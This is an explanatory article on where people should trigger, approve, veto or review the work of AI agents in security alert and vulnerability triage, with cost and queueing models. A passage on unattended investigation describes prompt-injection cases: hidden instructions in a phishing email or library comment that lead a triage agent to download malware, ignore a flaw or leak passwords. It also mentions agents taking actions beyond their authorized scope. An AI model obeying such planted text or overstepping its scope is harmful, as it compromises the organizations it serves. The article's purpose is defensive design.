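# Human approval in automated security triage: where people should start the work, approve it or check it afterwards

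## What automated security triage is and what roles people play in it

Automated security triage uses software to work out whether a sign of trouble in a computer system is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it. Much of that software has long followed fixed rules. Security teams now also use AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out steps such as searching logs, running commands, reading source code or writing a patch. An agent can take a case from the first signal to a proposed remedy without help, so the team has to choose where the work should wait for a person.

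### Two streams of work

Triage handles alerts and findings. An alert is a warning from a monitoring tool that an attack may be under way, for example after a login from an unusual country followed by a large download. A finding is a suspected or confirmed vulnerability in software.

Alerts go to the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems and responds to attacks. Tier 1 analysts usually do the initial triage, tier 2 analysts investigate and escalate, and tier 3 analysts hunt for threats and do forensic work, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, describes the process in more detail. Tools monitor networks and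 computers, and people or software analyze suspicious events. If the events meet set criteria, the organization declares an incident, validates it and ranks it against other incidents. It then contains the incident by limiting the attack in progress, for example by isolating a computer or disabling an account. After that, it removes the attacker's foothold and recovers. If an alert turns out to be harmless, an analyst or a program closes it early in this process.

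NIST assumes that machines do much of the early work. It says the volume of events is generally so high that organizations should rely on technical filters to reduce it to what people can read. NIST is less prescriptive about containment. It says organizations should consider letting their tools automatically quarantine malware or move an infected computer to an isolated network, and should also allow staff to choose such actions manually.

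For findings, CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives a comparable sequence of discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. CERT/CC is a coordination center that passes vulnerability reports between the people who find flaws and the vendors who fix them. In its model, a researcher reports a flaw and an analyst on the receiving side checks the report. An AI agent can do part of that checking earlier, by building a working test of the flaw before anyone outside hears of it. A pipeline with such an agent can run from discovery through confirmation, severity rating and reporting to a patch and its deployment. The recipient still has to judge the report. In a software project, the recipient is a maintainer, a person responsible for the project who must assess and fix what others send in.

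Findings also pass between organizations more often than alerts do. In the CERT/CC scheme, the vendor prepares the patch, but only the deployer, the organization that runs the software, can install it. The person running the agent may therefore have to wait for several people at other organizations to act on a finding.

### What happens if nobody answers

A gate is a point in such a pipeline where work stops until a stated condition, often human approval, is met. People can also watch the pipeline as it runs, with the power to interrupt it, or check its work afterwards. These arrangements differ in what happens if nobody responds. The names in the table are plain descriptions, and no standards body has adopted them.

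| Role | How the work runs | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A person must start the work | Nothing gets investigated |
| Approver | The system works unasked, and a person must agree before the result takes effect | The finished work waits |
| Veto | The result takes effect unless a person stops it within a set time | The result takes effect when the time runs out |
| After-the-fact review | The system acts alone, and people later check all or a sample of its decisions | The result stands, right or wrong |

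Suppose a company runs a web service where customers upload invoices. At 2 a.m., a routine scan flags a line of its code as suspicious because the service may accept a file name without checking it. If so, a stranger could read any file on the server.

Suppose an engineer on the security team holds the trigger role. The scan result goes onto a list. An agent is available to test the suspected flaw, but it starts only on request, so nobody knows whether the flaw is real until the engineer asks for the test. At 9 a.m. the engineer finds forty such entries, picks a few, and may get to this one on Thursday.

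When the engineer is the approver, the agent starts on its own at 2 a.m. It sets up a copy of the service, proves the flaw by reading a forbidden file, rates it as serious, writes a patch and runs the company's tests. By 2:40 the evidence and patch are ready for approval. The engineer opens them at nine, reviews the evidence for 15 minutes and lets the patch go live. The server is open to attack all night, but the engineer has a proven flaw and a candidate fix to judge rather than an unconfirmed entry on a list.

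Under a veto design, the agent sends a notice at 2:40 a.m. that the patch will go live at 3:40 unless someone objects. Everyone is asleep, so nobody objects and the patch closes the security hole. If the patch also rejects legitimate file names with accented letters, some customers cannot upload anything in the morning. A veto can prevent that mistake only if someone is awake to use it, so at night the one-hour window only delays the patch.

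With after-the-fact review, the patch goes live at 2:40. The engineer reads the record the next day or, if the team checks one case in ten, probably never reads it. After a later check, the team can reverse a bad patch and correct the agent's instructions, but it cannot take back a mistaken report that the agent has already sent to an outside maintainer.

Roles are assigned stage by stage, so one case can involve several of them. The company might let the agent confirm flaws alone, with people spot-checking the results afterwards, but require a person to approve patches. An approval at one stage also starts the next. For example, when an engineer approves sending a report to a maintainer, the maintainer's work begins. A trigger and an approver differ in how much finished work they have in front of them when they decide.

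Ndichu and colleagues define the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. Where people must start every investigation, that rate depends directly on staffing. In the other designs, an agent can produce a verdict, meaning a classification such as malicious or benign, for every alert. A shortage of people then limits how much checking gets done.

### Levels and stages of automation

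Engineers had worked out much of this before computer security became a profession. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied remote control of undersea vehicles and became known for its scale of ten levels of automation. The scale runs from a person doing everything to the machine acting without regard to the person. Steps in between correspond closely to the roles above. At one, the machine acts if the person approves; at the next, it acts unless the person stops it in time; and higher up, it acts and then informs the person. The trigger role fits less neatly because the scale mostly covers who chooses and carries out an action, and barely covers whether an investigation starts.

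Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions (gathering information, analyzing it, deciding and acting) and let each have its own level of automation, instead of rating the whole system on a single scale. For example, when an alert comes in about an employee's laptop, a system may fetch the login records and compare them with past behavior by itself, propose a verdict of "malicious", and still wait for a person before it cuts the laptop off the network. A single level of automation can't describe that system. Critics of the single scale also objected that it only allows for cases where more automation means less human control. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than expected.

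Scales of automation levels are still popular in security. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose five levels, from manual to fully autonomous, and tie each to the analyst's role and to a threshold of trust that depends on the task. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, uses six, adapted from the levels of driving automation. These scales are useful for comparing whole products, but they are too coarse for designing a pipeline unless applied stage by stage.

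### Why "human in the loop" is too vague

Most people use the phrase "human in the loop", which has the same weakness to a greater degree. It means that a person is involved somewhere but doesn't specify at which stage.

A system described as autonomous may still rely on human approval, as XBOW, an AI system that searches for vulnerabilities, shows. In 2025 it topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Its maker called it "fully autonomous" but also acknowledged, as Mayoral-Vilches points out, that its security team reviewed the reports before submission to comply with the platform's policy on automated tools. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the search may have run without people while staff acted as approvers of the reports. Mayoral-Vilches, whose company builds a competing agent, goes further and concludes that the system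 was only semi-autonomous. He counts a system as having a human in the loop even if a person only reviews its work later or could veto it at some point.

Other papers define these terms differently. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a distinction from Baum and Laux. A person is *in* the loop if the process generates no output without their contribution, and *on* the loop if they stand outside the default chain of events but can prevent, modify or override its results. By that definition, people who start or approve the work are in the loop, while people who can veto it or review it later are on the loop. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) nearly reverses this, using "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI drives decisions and people step in selectively. Its preferred term for systems in which a person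 keeps the final decision throughout is "AI-in-the-loop".

Baum and Laux would say that an analyst who must approve every verdict is in the loop, while the *Decoupled* paper would say that the analyst works with an AI in the loop. An analyst with a one-hour veto is in the loop for Mayoral-Vilches but on the loop for Baum and Laux. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the confusion over these terms to three separate histories that have since merged: aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorizes consequential actions; and machine learning, where people's responses are used for further training.

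The stage at which a person steps in determines what they can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists positions from setting a goal or approving a plan to inspecting the finished product or investigating an incident, each with its own information, delay and workload. According to the paper, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a command. In the invoice case, an engineer who agrees at 2 a.m. that the agent should "fix the file-name problem" has approved a sensible plan but cannot know about the accented letters.

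### Errors, base rates and automation bias

A false positive is a harmless item that a person or system judges dangerous, and a false negative is a dangerous item judged harmless. Precision is the share of items judged dangerous that are dangerous, so false positives lower it. Recall is the share of dangerous items that the system catches, so false negatives lower it. The base rate is the share of real attacks among all items, and when it is low, it can make both measures quite different from accuracy.

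A hypothetical SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 come from real attacks. An agent catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts, about 100, so it flags about 109 in total. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is 9 in 109, or about 8%. It closes the other 9,891 or so alerts as benign, including one real attack.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works through a more extreme example. It assumes a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. Lowering its detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, but raising the false alarm rate to one in 1,000 would reduce it to around 2%, even with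 perfect detection. How far an alarm can be trusted therefore depends much more on the false alarm rate than on how many attacks the detector misses.

Axelsson's inputs were assumptions, but field data also suggest a low base rate. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured network alerts in a working SOC. Ndichu and colleagues give the result as roughly 0.01% of daily alerts linked to true attacks, a tenth of the base rate in the example above. At that base rate, an agent with the same error rates would have a precision of just under 1%. This was one SOC, and others may differ a good deal. False positives are also harder to count than the definitions suggest, because analysts separate false alarms, where nothing relevant to security happened, from benign triggers, where the tool correctly spotted something the organization has chosen to tolerate,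 such as an outdated program it still needs. Two teams with similar alerts can report very different false positive rates if only one of them counts benign triggers as false positives.

Which errors a reviewer can catch depends on which alerts they see. In this example, a person who must approve every "malicious" verdict sees the 109 flagged alerts and can stop the agent from isolating the computers of about a hundred innocent users. They don't see the missed attack, because the agent closed that alert. A random check of 100 closures a day would find it about one time in a hundred.

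A reviewer may approve a wrong verdict even with the relevant alert on the screen. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without looking for evidence against it. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong verdict without checking it against other information, or even when other information contradicts it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on automated and decision support systems, found that complacency, a related problem, arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Competing tasks are normal in a SOC, so assigning senior staff to the approval step is unlikely to be enough by itself.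 Daily experience would also reinforce the habit, because a reviewer who confirmed every "benign" verdict in the example would be right 9,890 times out of 9,891.

Human review can stop errors, but it takes time and attention. At ten minutes each, the 109 flagged alerts would take about 18 hours of work a day, more than two shifts. Spending one minute on each closed alert would add 165 hours. Real attacks continue while their alerts wait, and reviewers tend to look less closely as they handle more similar requests.

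## Deciding what the system may start without being asked

Starting investigations is usually the first human role to remove from a triage pipeline. An agent investigating an alert mostly reads log entries, source code, login histories and reputation records for internet addresses. If it searches the wrong log or reaches the wrong conclusion, it has changed nothing in the company's systems, and someone can run the investigation again. A skipped investigation is harder to correct, because nobody knows which of the waiting items was the real attack. In the invoice case, an agent that starts by itself could test all forty entries overnight and let the engineer choose among the results.

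Repeating the same audit is also useful, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* recommends auditing the same code several times, since a second run sometimes finds entirely different flaws. A person who has to request every run is unlikely to ask for another after a clean result.

Reading still carries some risk. It costs money, it may send confidential data to a model provider, and it may expose the agent to text that an attacker wrote to manipulate it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, advises organizations to introduce agents in steps and keep them to low-risk tasks. Whether an unattended investigation counts as low-risk depends mainly on the agent's permissions.

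### Permissions for unattended investigation

The main danger is prompt injection, in which a model treats text it is processing as instructions. Triage agents are especially exposed because attackers write much of the text these agents read. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a phishing email with hidden instructions that make an email-monitoring agent download malware. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), guidance from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, warns that a comment in a third-party library's source code could contain instructions to ignore a vulnerability or send out the passwords stored in the agent's environment. In February 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, an attacker reportedly used prompt injection against the automatic issue-triage agent of Cline, a coding tool, as one step towards publishing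 an unauthorized release.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session unless a person approves its actions or another reliable check does the same job. The properties are processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change something or communicate with the outside. A triage agent has to read what attackers write and usually needs confidential logs or code, so it already has the first two. It can therefore work unattended only if it cannot change systems or send anything out, which is the basic argument for read-only access.

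Read-only access can still leak data. If an agent can write its own search queries or web addresses, an attacker's instructions can make it include a password in them. One of Meta's examples therefore lets an agent use only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it has constructed. For triage, a reputation lookup that accepts only an IP address is safer than an open web browser. Meta also warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's ordinary mistakes.

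A small tool set saves money too. Elastic, which sells search and security software, starts an investigation for every alert in its own SOC. Fixed database queries first close the alerts that match known harmless patterns, without using a model. A narrow triage agent then uses about 50,000 tokens (units of text) on each remaining alert, where a general-purpose agent can use 500,000 or more. Agents for particular systems follow if the case needs them. The one for Mac computers has a handful of query tools and a 120-second time limit. Elastic says the whole investigation takes under three minutes, compared with 30 by hand.

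Isolation limits the damage if an agent is hijacked anyway. Czarniak recommends running agents in sealed containers with few privileges and giving them credentials that expire quickly and work only for the repository and branch under review. An attacker who took over such an agent could read one codebase for a short time but could not reach others. Czarniak also recommends agreements that prohibit model providers from keeping the company's code.

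### A bug-report pipeline that starts automatically

Elastic also pays outsiders who report flaws in its products through HackerOne. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, the program received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together, because language models let people produce reports with almost no effort. A typical report takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes, and most of the time spent on reports goes to ones the company rejects.

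HackerOne's own AI screens the submissions first, and only those it marks for validation go further. When one arrives in Elastic's database, a fixed workflow starts automatically. It checks whether there is room for another virtual machine, tries again later if there isn't, and otherwise creates a fresh machine on which an agent works through eight stages:

1. Summarize what the reporter claims, and for which product and version.
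2. Judge whether this is a security flaw or normal product behavior.
3. Judge whether a realistic attacker would gain anything from it.
4. Check that the company still maintains the product and version.
5. Score the severity independently.
6. Work out whether the system can reproduce the flaw, and in what environment.
7. Recommend reproducing it, accepting it as theoretical, rejecting it or asking the reporter for more information.
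8. Look back over the analysis for signs that it copied the reporter's framing or departed from past decisions.

In the third stage, which Elastic considers the most important, the agent has to identify who the attacker would be, what access that person already has, and whether the flaw exists only in an unusual configuration. A flaw poses little real risk if only an administrator can exploit it and could do the same thing through the normal settings. The second stage relies on rules specific to the company. For example, several Elastic products fetch web addresses by design, which a general-purpose model might report as a vulnerability.

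A separate adversarial review follows. The reviewing agent assesses the original report before it receives the analysis, so the analysis cannot influence its assessment. It can then agree, correct details or disagree. If it disagrees, the pipeline stops and a security engineer receives both assessments. In Elastic's tests, the review caught problems such as inflated severity scores in roughly 15% of cases.

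If the analysis recommends reproduction, the workflow creates a second machine, separate from the one that analyzed the report, installs the relevant products and carries out the reporter's steps. This is the riskiest part, because the system is running a stranger's instructions. The steps run in a container with no internet access by default and a five-minute limit. Both machines shut down after 30 minutes. The analysis rejects about 70% of reports before this stage. Reproduction confirms about half of the reports it tests, and the others often turn out to involve an outdated version or expected behavior.

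Finally, the workflow posts the analysis, the review and any test result as an internal comment on the HackerOne report. An engineer reads it and decides whether to reply to the reporter, open a ticket for the product team or run the analysis again. The agents cannot take any of these steps, and they never hold the HackerOne credentials. A malicious report that took control of the analysis could produce a misleading comment, but it could not make the agent send a public reply. The workflow starts without a person, but a person must still approve every external action.

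Analyzing a typical report costs about $2, so 1,390 reports would cost around $2,800. Reading them by hand would take engineers roughly 700 to 1,400 hours. On 764 reports with known outcomes, the system agreed with the human decision 85% of the time, though high agreement is easy to reach when most reports are invalid. Precision was lower, at 68% on a sample of 300 reports that Elastic used for tuning, meaning people had rejected about a third of the reports the system would have accepted. Elastic has not yet published accuracy figures from live use.

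Elastic writes that the remaining 15% go straight to people, but nobody can pick those reports out in advance, since the figure comes from comparing the system's answers with decisions that people had already made. The pipeline can instead pick out the reports on which its two agents disagree. Elastic also argues that accuracy affects only efficiency, not safety, because a person reviews every report before any external action. That holds for the automatic start, where a bad analysis wastes $2. It is less certain at the final review, where a well-argued rejection might lead an engineer to close a report of a real flaw.

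### Finding flaws without running code

GitHub's Security Lab got useful results without the reproduction stage. The lab regularly scans open-source projects with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for risky patterns. Many of CodeQL's false positives are obvious to a person but hard to describe in a rule. For example, it may flag an automated build script as exploitable by outsiders even though a check elsewhere allows only maintainers to start it.

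The lab's taskflows break the triage of such alerts into small tasks for a language model. The model gathers facts about each alert, such as which events start the script and what permissions it has, and compares them with known causes of false positives. It then writes a report with file names and line numbers and checks it for gaps. The taskflow drops incomplete or inconsistent reports and files the rest for a person to review. The model could only fetch and search files, not run code, and the lab did not ask it to write exploits. The lab still found about 30 real vulnerabilities. GitHub does not say how many real flaws the model dismissed, so its recall is largely unknown.

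Later taskflows look for flaws from scratch. A person still triggers the work, but one command starts an audit of a whole repository, which can take an hour or two if the repository is medium-sized. GitHub reports that across more than 40 repositories, the model suggested 1,003 possible issues and marked 139 of them as vulnerabilities. The team merged duplicates, which left 91 for researchers to check by hand. They rejected 20 as false positives and 52 as too minor, and kept 19 serious ones to report. The model made about 25 suggestions per repository, usually over a couple of runs, and people had to check fewer than one in ten of them.

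### A companion that analysts chose to use

Researchers at the University of South Florida built a "SOC AI companion" that works only when an analyst asks. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university SOC, where students do most of the tier 1 work and two of the researchers joined them as analysts. An analyst starts an investigation by entering a ticket number or pasting in an alert. The companion looks up the outside address in reputation services, searches the logs for the internal computer that contacted it, traces that computer to its owner and drafts a report in the SOC's usual format. It can call only a fixed set of read-only functions, and the model runs on a machine inside the SOC, so internal data stays there.

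In an earlier test, reported in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou had two researchers process eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent. The agent was faster on seven, and they put the average saving at about 40%. Much of that saving may have come from seeing a ticket for the second time. On the four tickets done by hand first, the assisted pass took 56% less time in total, but on the four where the agent went first, it took only 4% less than the manual pass that followed. First attempts averaged about 16 minutes by hand and about 10 with the agent, but these were on different tickets. The researchers had also built the tool themselves.

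The later study involved six of the SOC's own analysts and 108 live tickets, 100 of which came from three of the analysts. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the companion saved these three between 30% and 50% of their time, but the manual baseline was the analysts' own recollection. Two of them closed assisted tickets in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes, and estimated that manual work took 10 to 20 minutes and about 15 minutes, respectively. The third took a median of 20.6 minutes with assistance, compared with an estimate of 8 minutes for a routine ticket. Interruptions counted towards the assisted times, so the real saving could be larger.

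Analysts used the companion on 1.4% of tickets in the first four weeks. They normally attached screenshots of each lookup to their reports and did not trust a model's written summary of the same information. Use began to rise after the researchers made the tool capture the screenshots. It reached 47.9% of tickets over the last four weeks and peaked at 65.4% in one of them. Other things also changed during that period, including the report layout.

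The analysts used at least part of the draft text on 91% of the tickets but kept the verdict on only 67%. Most of the gap came from the agent's cautious verdicts. It labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved a tunneling service that students often run on the university network, a fact the analysts knew but the agent didn't have. In one case the agent invented a suspicious web domain, and the analyst found out only by asking where it had come from. Since the analysts read the drafts before deciding, their agreement with the agent is not an independent measure of its accuracy.

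Voluntary use had benefits. The low initial uptake showed the researchers that something was wrong, which mandatory use might have hidden. Analysts could also ignore the agent when they knew better, and they could rewrite its standing instructions to suit their own habits. On about half of the tickets, they used a version they had written.

But even in the busiest week, about a third of tickets got no help from the agent. In this SOC a person still worked through them, which took more time. In a SOC with more alerts than its staff can read, the same share might go uninvestigated. Analysts also had to wait for each report after asking for it, which one of them called a drawback. And because they chose which tickets to bring, perhaps favoring those they expected the agent to handle well, the study cannot show how the agent would perform on the whole queue.

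A SOC could keep most of the benefits by running the agent on every ticket and letting analysts choose whether to use the draft. With read-only tools, this would mainly add computing costs. The report would be ready when the analyst opened the ticket, and the team would have results for difficult alerts as well as easy ones.

### Where a person should still start the work

Some investigations go beyond reading, or beyond what the organization has a right to examine. Testing someone else's system is the clearest case, because it needs the owner's permission. Even GitHub's taskflows, which only read code, can open issues in a project's tracker. The lab asks users to get consent from the owners of other people's repositories before running the taskflows on them. Czarniak says cloud and model providers often block automated attacks by default, so a company also needs clear testing agreements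 with them.

A person also needs to decide whether to run an exploit against a live service. In the invoice case, the agent proved the flaw by reading a forbidden file on a copy of the service. On the real server, the same test could have exposed a customer's documents. A badly formed test can also crash an unrelated process, and Czarniak warns that an agent may then mistake the crash for a successful exploit. If a realistic copy exists, the agent can usually prove the flaw there without asking.

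Scope can also widen during an investigation. Suppose an agent looking into a phishing email finds a stolen password that may also work on a supplier's website. Nobody has authorized the agent to log in and check, so it should record the lead and stop. A person can then decide whether to open a new investigation. *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, focuses mainly on the risk that an agent takes consequential actions outside its intended scope. This can happen because of bad instructions, manipulated input or errors that build up over many steps. Narrow credentials are a stronger safeguard than a written instruction to stay within scope, because a hijacked agent may ignore the instruction.

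Large spending also needs approval. An agent trying to prove a flaw can get stuck writing one failed script after another, so Czarniak recommends limits on time and on the number of attempts. At Elastic's published costs, the most expensive report comes to about $6, so a spending cap of $10 would stop only runs that had gone wrong.

People can settle most of these limits in advance. An owner might approve a list of repositories, a test environment and a monthly budget, and let the agent start any work within those limits. *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models*, by Guillardoy and Nickels, describes how Okta, which sells login and identity software, did something similar with its own code. Okta's staff first chose what to scan, beginning with the software that customers install themselves. Agents then searched the code on their own, using four pipelines and two models across hundreds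 of repositories. Okta accepted that this would produce duplicates and more false positives.

Okta's experts also started investigations themselves, pointing agents at risky areas such as complicated login procedures. They could open the saved record of an automatic scan at any step and steer the agent from there. Guillardoy and Nickels found that guided work gave better results and uncovered flaws that the unguided agents might have missed. They give no counts, so the size of the advantage is unknown, but the finding is still a good reason to let experts start extra investigations even when the routine ones start automatically.

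Czarniak would be more selective than Okta, because agents can produce findings faster than engineers can check them. He would reserve intensive audits for important code where a test can clearly show whether a finding is real, as when a memory error crashes a program. That would save work, but it could leave out code where audits turn up many suspected vulnerabilities. In GitHub's audits, the largest group of these, 38 of 139, involved access control, where a successful attack usually doesn't crash the program.

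After Okta's broad search, its product security engineers spent many weeks checking, reproducing and reporting the vulnerabilities. The models regularly overrated the severity of their findings, for instance by assuming that code was exposed to the internet when it wasn't. Only people triaged the findings that might qualify for a CVE, a public identifier for a vulnerability.

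## Working out when waiting for approval costs more than it saves

An agent that starts investigations by itself also finishes patches when nobody is there to approve them. In the invoice case, waiting for the engineer might have stopped a faulty patch, but it left the server open to attack until morning. A team can compare these two risks by estimating the financial loss from each.

### A rule for a single approval

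Suppose an agent proposes an action, such as installing a patch, and the team can either let it take effect at once or make it wait for a person. The choice depends on seven quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the proposed action is wrong
- *d*, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops
- *W*, the cost of a wrong action that takes effect
- *h*, the chance per hour that an attacker exploits the flaw on this system
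- *T*, the number of hours that approval adds
- *B*, the cost of a breach
- *c*, the cost of the review

The gate saves *W* whenever the action is wrong and the reviewer stops it, which is worth *p·d·W* on average. If the action is right, the system stays exposed for *T* more hours for no benefit, at an expected cost of *h·T·B*. The review costs *c* in either case. The gate therefore pays when

*p·d·W* > (1 − *p*)·*h·T·B* + *c*

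Solving for *T* gives the longest average wait at which the gate still breaks even:

*T* = (*p·d·W* − *c*) / ((1 − *p*)·*h·B*)

This example uses assumed numbers throughout, for a patch to a web service that anyone on the internet can reach. The agent gets 2% of its patches wrong, the reviewer stops half of those, and a wrong patch costs $50,000. The hourly chance of exploitation is 0.0001, or roughly 7% a month. A breach costs $2 million and a review costs $50.

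The gate then saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $50,000, or $500 per patch. Each hour of waiting costs 0.98 × 0.0001 × $2 million, or $196. Including the review, a one-hour wait costs $246, which is less than the gate saves, while a 24-hour wait costs about $4,750, more than nine times what it saves. The break-even point is about 2.3 hours, so waiting for approval is worthwhile when a reviewer is on shift but not when the request will go unread until the next morning.

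For an internal system that few attackers can reach, *h* might be 0.000001. An hour of waiting then costs about $2, and a 24-hour gate costs only $97. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Longest wait at which the gate pays |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.3 hours |
| Internal system (*h* = 0.000001) | 9.6 days |
| Attackers are scanning the internet for the flaw (*h* = 0.01) | 1.4 minutes |
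| The agent gets 10% of patches wrong | 13.6 hours |
| The reviewer stops only 10% of wrong patches | 15 minutes |
| A wrong patch is easy to undo and costs $5,000 | No wait at all |

The hourly chance of exploitation matters most, because it can vary by a factor of thousands between systems. The reviewer's detection rate also matters a lot, since in this example the gate loses money at any rate below 5%, even if the reviewer answers instantly. Teams rarely know this rate, but they can measure it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends mixing known-bad outputs into the approval requests and counting how many the reviewers catch.

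### What the rule leaves out

The most serious omission is that reviewers also refuse good actions. Suppose the reviewer in the example wrongly refuses 2% of good patches, and each refused patch takes another week to go live. A week of exposure costs $33,600, so the refusals add about $660 to the average cost of a review, which is more than the $500 the gate saves. The gate would then lose money however quickly the reviewer worked. Refusing patches whenever in doubt can therefore leave the company worse off, even if it looks careful.

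The rule also treats a wrong patch as giving no protection. The invoice patch broke uploads for some customers but closed the hole, so delaying it also left the hole open longer. With only 2% of patches wrong, this simplification barely changes the result. It would matter more for an agent whose patches often close the hole but break something else.

Averages can mislead when a single loss is very large. A hospital may reasonably accept a long expected delay to avoid a small chance of shutting down its patient records. Errors can also come in groups, as when an agent installs the same faulty patch on a thousand servers. The team should then treat the whole batch as one action, which makes *W* much larger and one review much more valuable.

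Finally, the rule compares waiting with acting at once, but a team can often do something in between, such as switching off invoice uploads until the engineer wakes up. If that temporary measure reduces the chance of exploitation tenfold, the break-even wait in the example rises from 2.3 hours to 23, which is long enough to wait for the engineer.

### How a queue lengthens the wait

The wait depends on how many other requests are in front of the reviewer. Suppose a review takes ten minutes on average, so one person can handle μ = 6 cases an hour, and λ cases arrive each hour at random times. The standard formula for the average time from arrival to decision, including the review, is

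1 / (μ − λ)

When 5 cases arrive an hour, each takes 1 hour on average, including the wait, even though the reviewer spends only ten minutes on it. At 5.7 arrivals an hour, the average rises to 3.3 hours. At 6, the queue grows without limit because the reviewer can never make up the time lost when it is empty. In the patch example, the gate saves money at 5 arrivals an hour but loses money at 5.7.

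The formula assumes that review times vary a lot and that someone is always on duty. If the only reviewer goes home at 5 p.m. and returns at 9 a.m., a request that arrives at 5:01 p.m. waits almost 16 hours, even if the queue is empty.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, uses a more general version of the formula that covers several reviewers sharing one queue. Under this version, adding a second reviewer at 5.7 arrivals an hour would cut the average time from 3.3 hours to about 13 minutes. When a queue is close to its limit, extra staff therefore reduce delays by far more than in proportion to their number.

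More careful reviewing makes cases take longer to clear. If the reviewer spends 11 minutes per case instead of 10, the average time from arrival to decision at 5 arrivals an hour rises from 1 hour to 2.2. At 12 minutes, the queue grows without limit. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in a model of people checking AI drafts, where a minute spent on one draft holds up every task behind it. The model's reviewer checks a draft only if its perceived risk exceeds a threshold set by the harm congestion causes, and spends longer on riskier drafts.

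Counting the delay to other cases also changes the result of the cost rule. At 5 arrivals an hour, each extra case adds about six hours of waiting, one for itself and five spread over the others. At $196 an hour, that wait costs nearly $1,200, although requiring approval still saves money on average. If all the patches were alike, the team would do best to send about 4.4 an hour to the reviewer and let the others take effect without approval. In practice, it should exempt the patches for which review is worth least.

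A team therefore needs a limit on the number of requests as well as a rule about which ones qualify. *Risks and Controls* suggests setting a maximum load for each reviewer and risk level and tracking the age of the queue. If the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a cap on total review time, for example 100 hours a week, so that reviewers have time to examine the cases they receive. The team still has to decide what happens to cases that would exceed the cap.

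According to *SARC*, an approval process is too slow if the wait is longer than the time in which someone could still easily undo the action. Its remedies include adding reviewers, sending them fewer cases and refusing the action by default. Refusing by default is sensible for a request to delete a database but a poor choice for an urgent patch, because it leaves the flaw unfixed.

### How quickly attackers exploit new flaws

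Statistics on the speed of attacks can help estimate *h*, but they are easy to misread because nearly all of them cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers went on to exploit.

The company VulnCheck collects public evidence of exploitation. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) identified 495 vulnerabilities for which such evidence first appeared in the first half of 2026, equal to only 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in that period. For 23.43% of the 495, the evidence dated from on or before the day the CVE came out, so roughly one flaw was under attack by publication day for every 300 new CVEs. The full edition, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), lists another 75 that attackers exploited within 31 days and 148 for which the first evidence came more than a year after publication.

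Other sources cover different sets of flaws or measure time from different events. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) uses data on attacks against real servers that run the company's software, so it covers only flaws that an attacker can reach over the internet. Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports figures for the third quarter of 2026 from the security company Rapid7, which concentrates on severe flaws. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) measures time from the release of a proof of concept, which is public code that shows how to exploit a flaw. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses data from the Zero Day Clock, which tracks how soon exploitation follows disclosure.

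In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), of Luxembourg's computer incident response center, report the longest delays. They combined several open catalogs and kept the source of every date.

| Source | What it counts | Start of the clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity | 495 newly known exploited flaws | CVE publication | 23.43% by publication day; median 80 days |
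| CrowdSec | 332 exploited flaws reachable over the internet | CVE publication | 36% within a day; 63% within a week |
| Pogorelec, on Rapid7 | Exploitation of severe flaws; 43 newly exploited in the quarter | Disclosure | 71% within a week; average 3 days |
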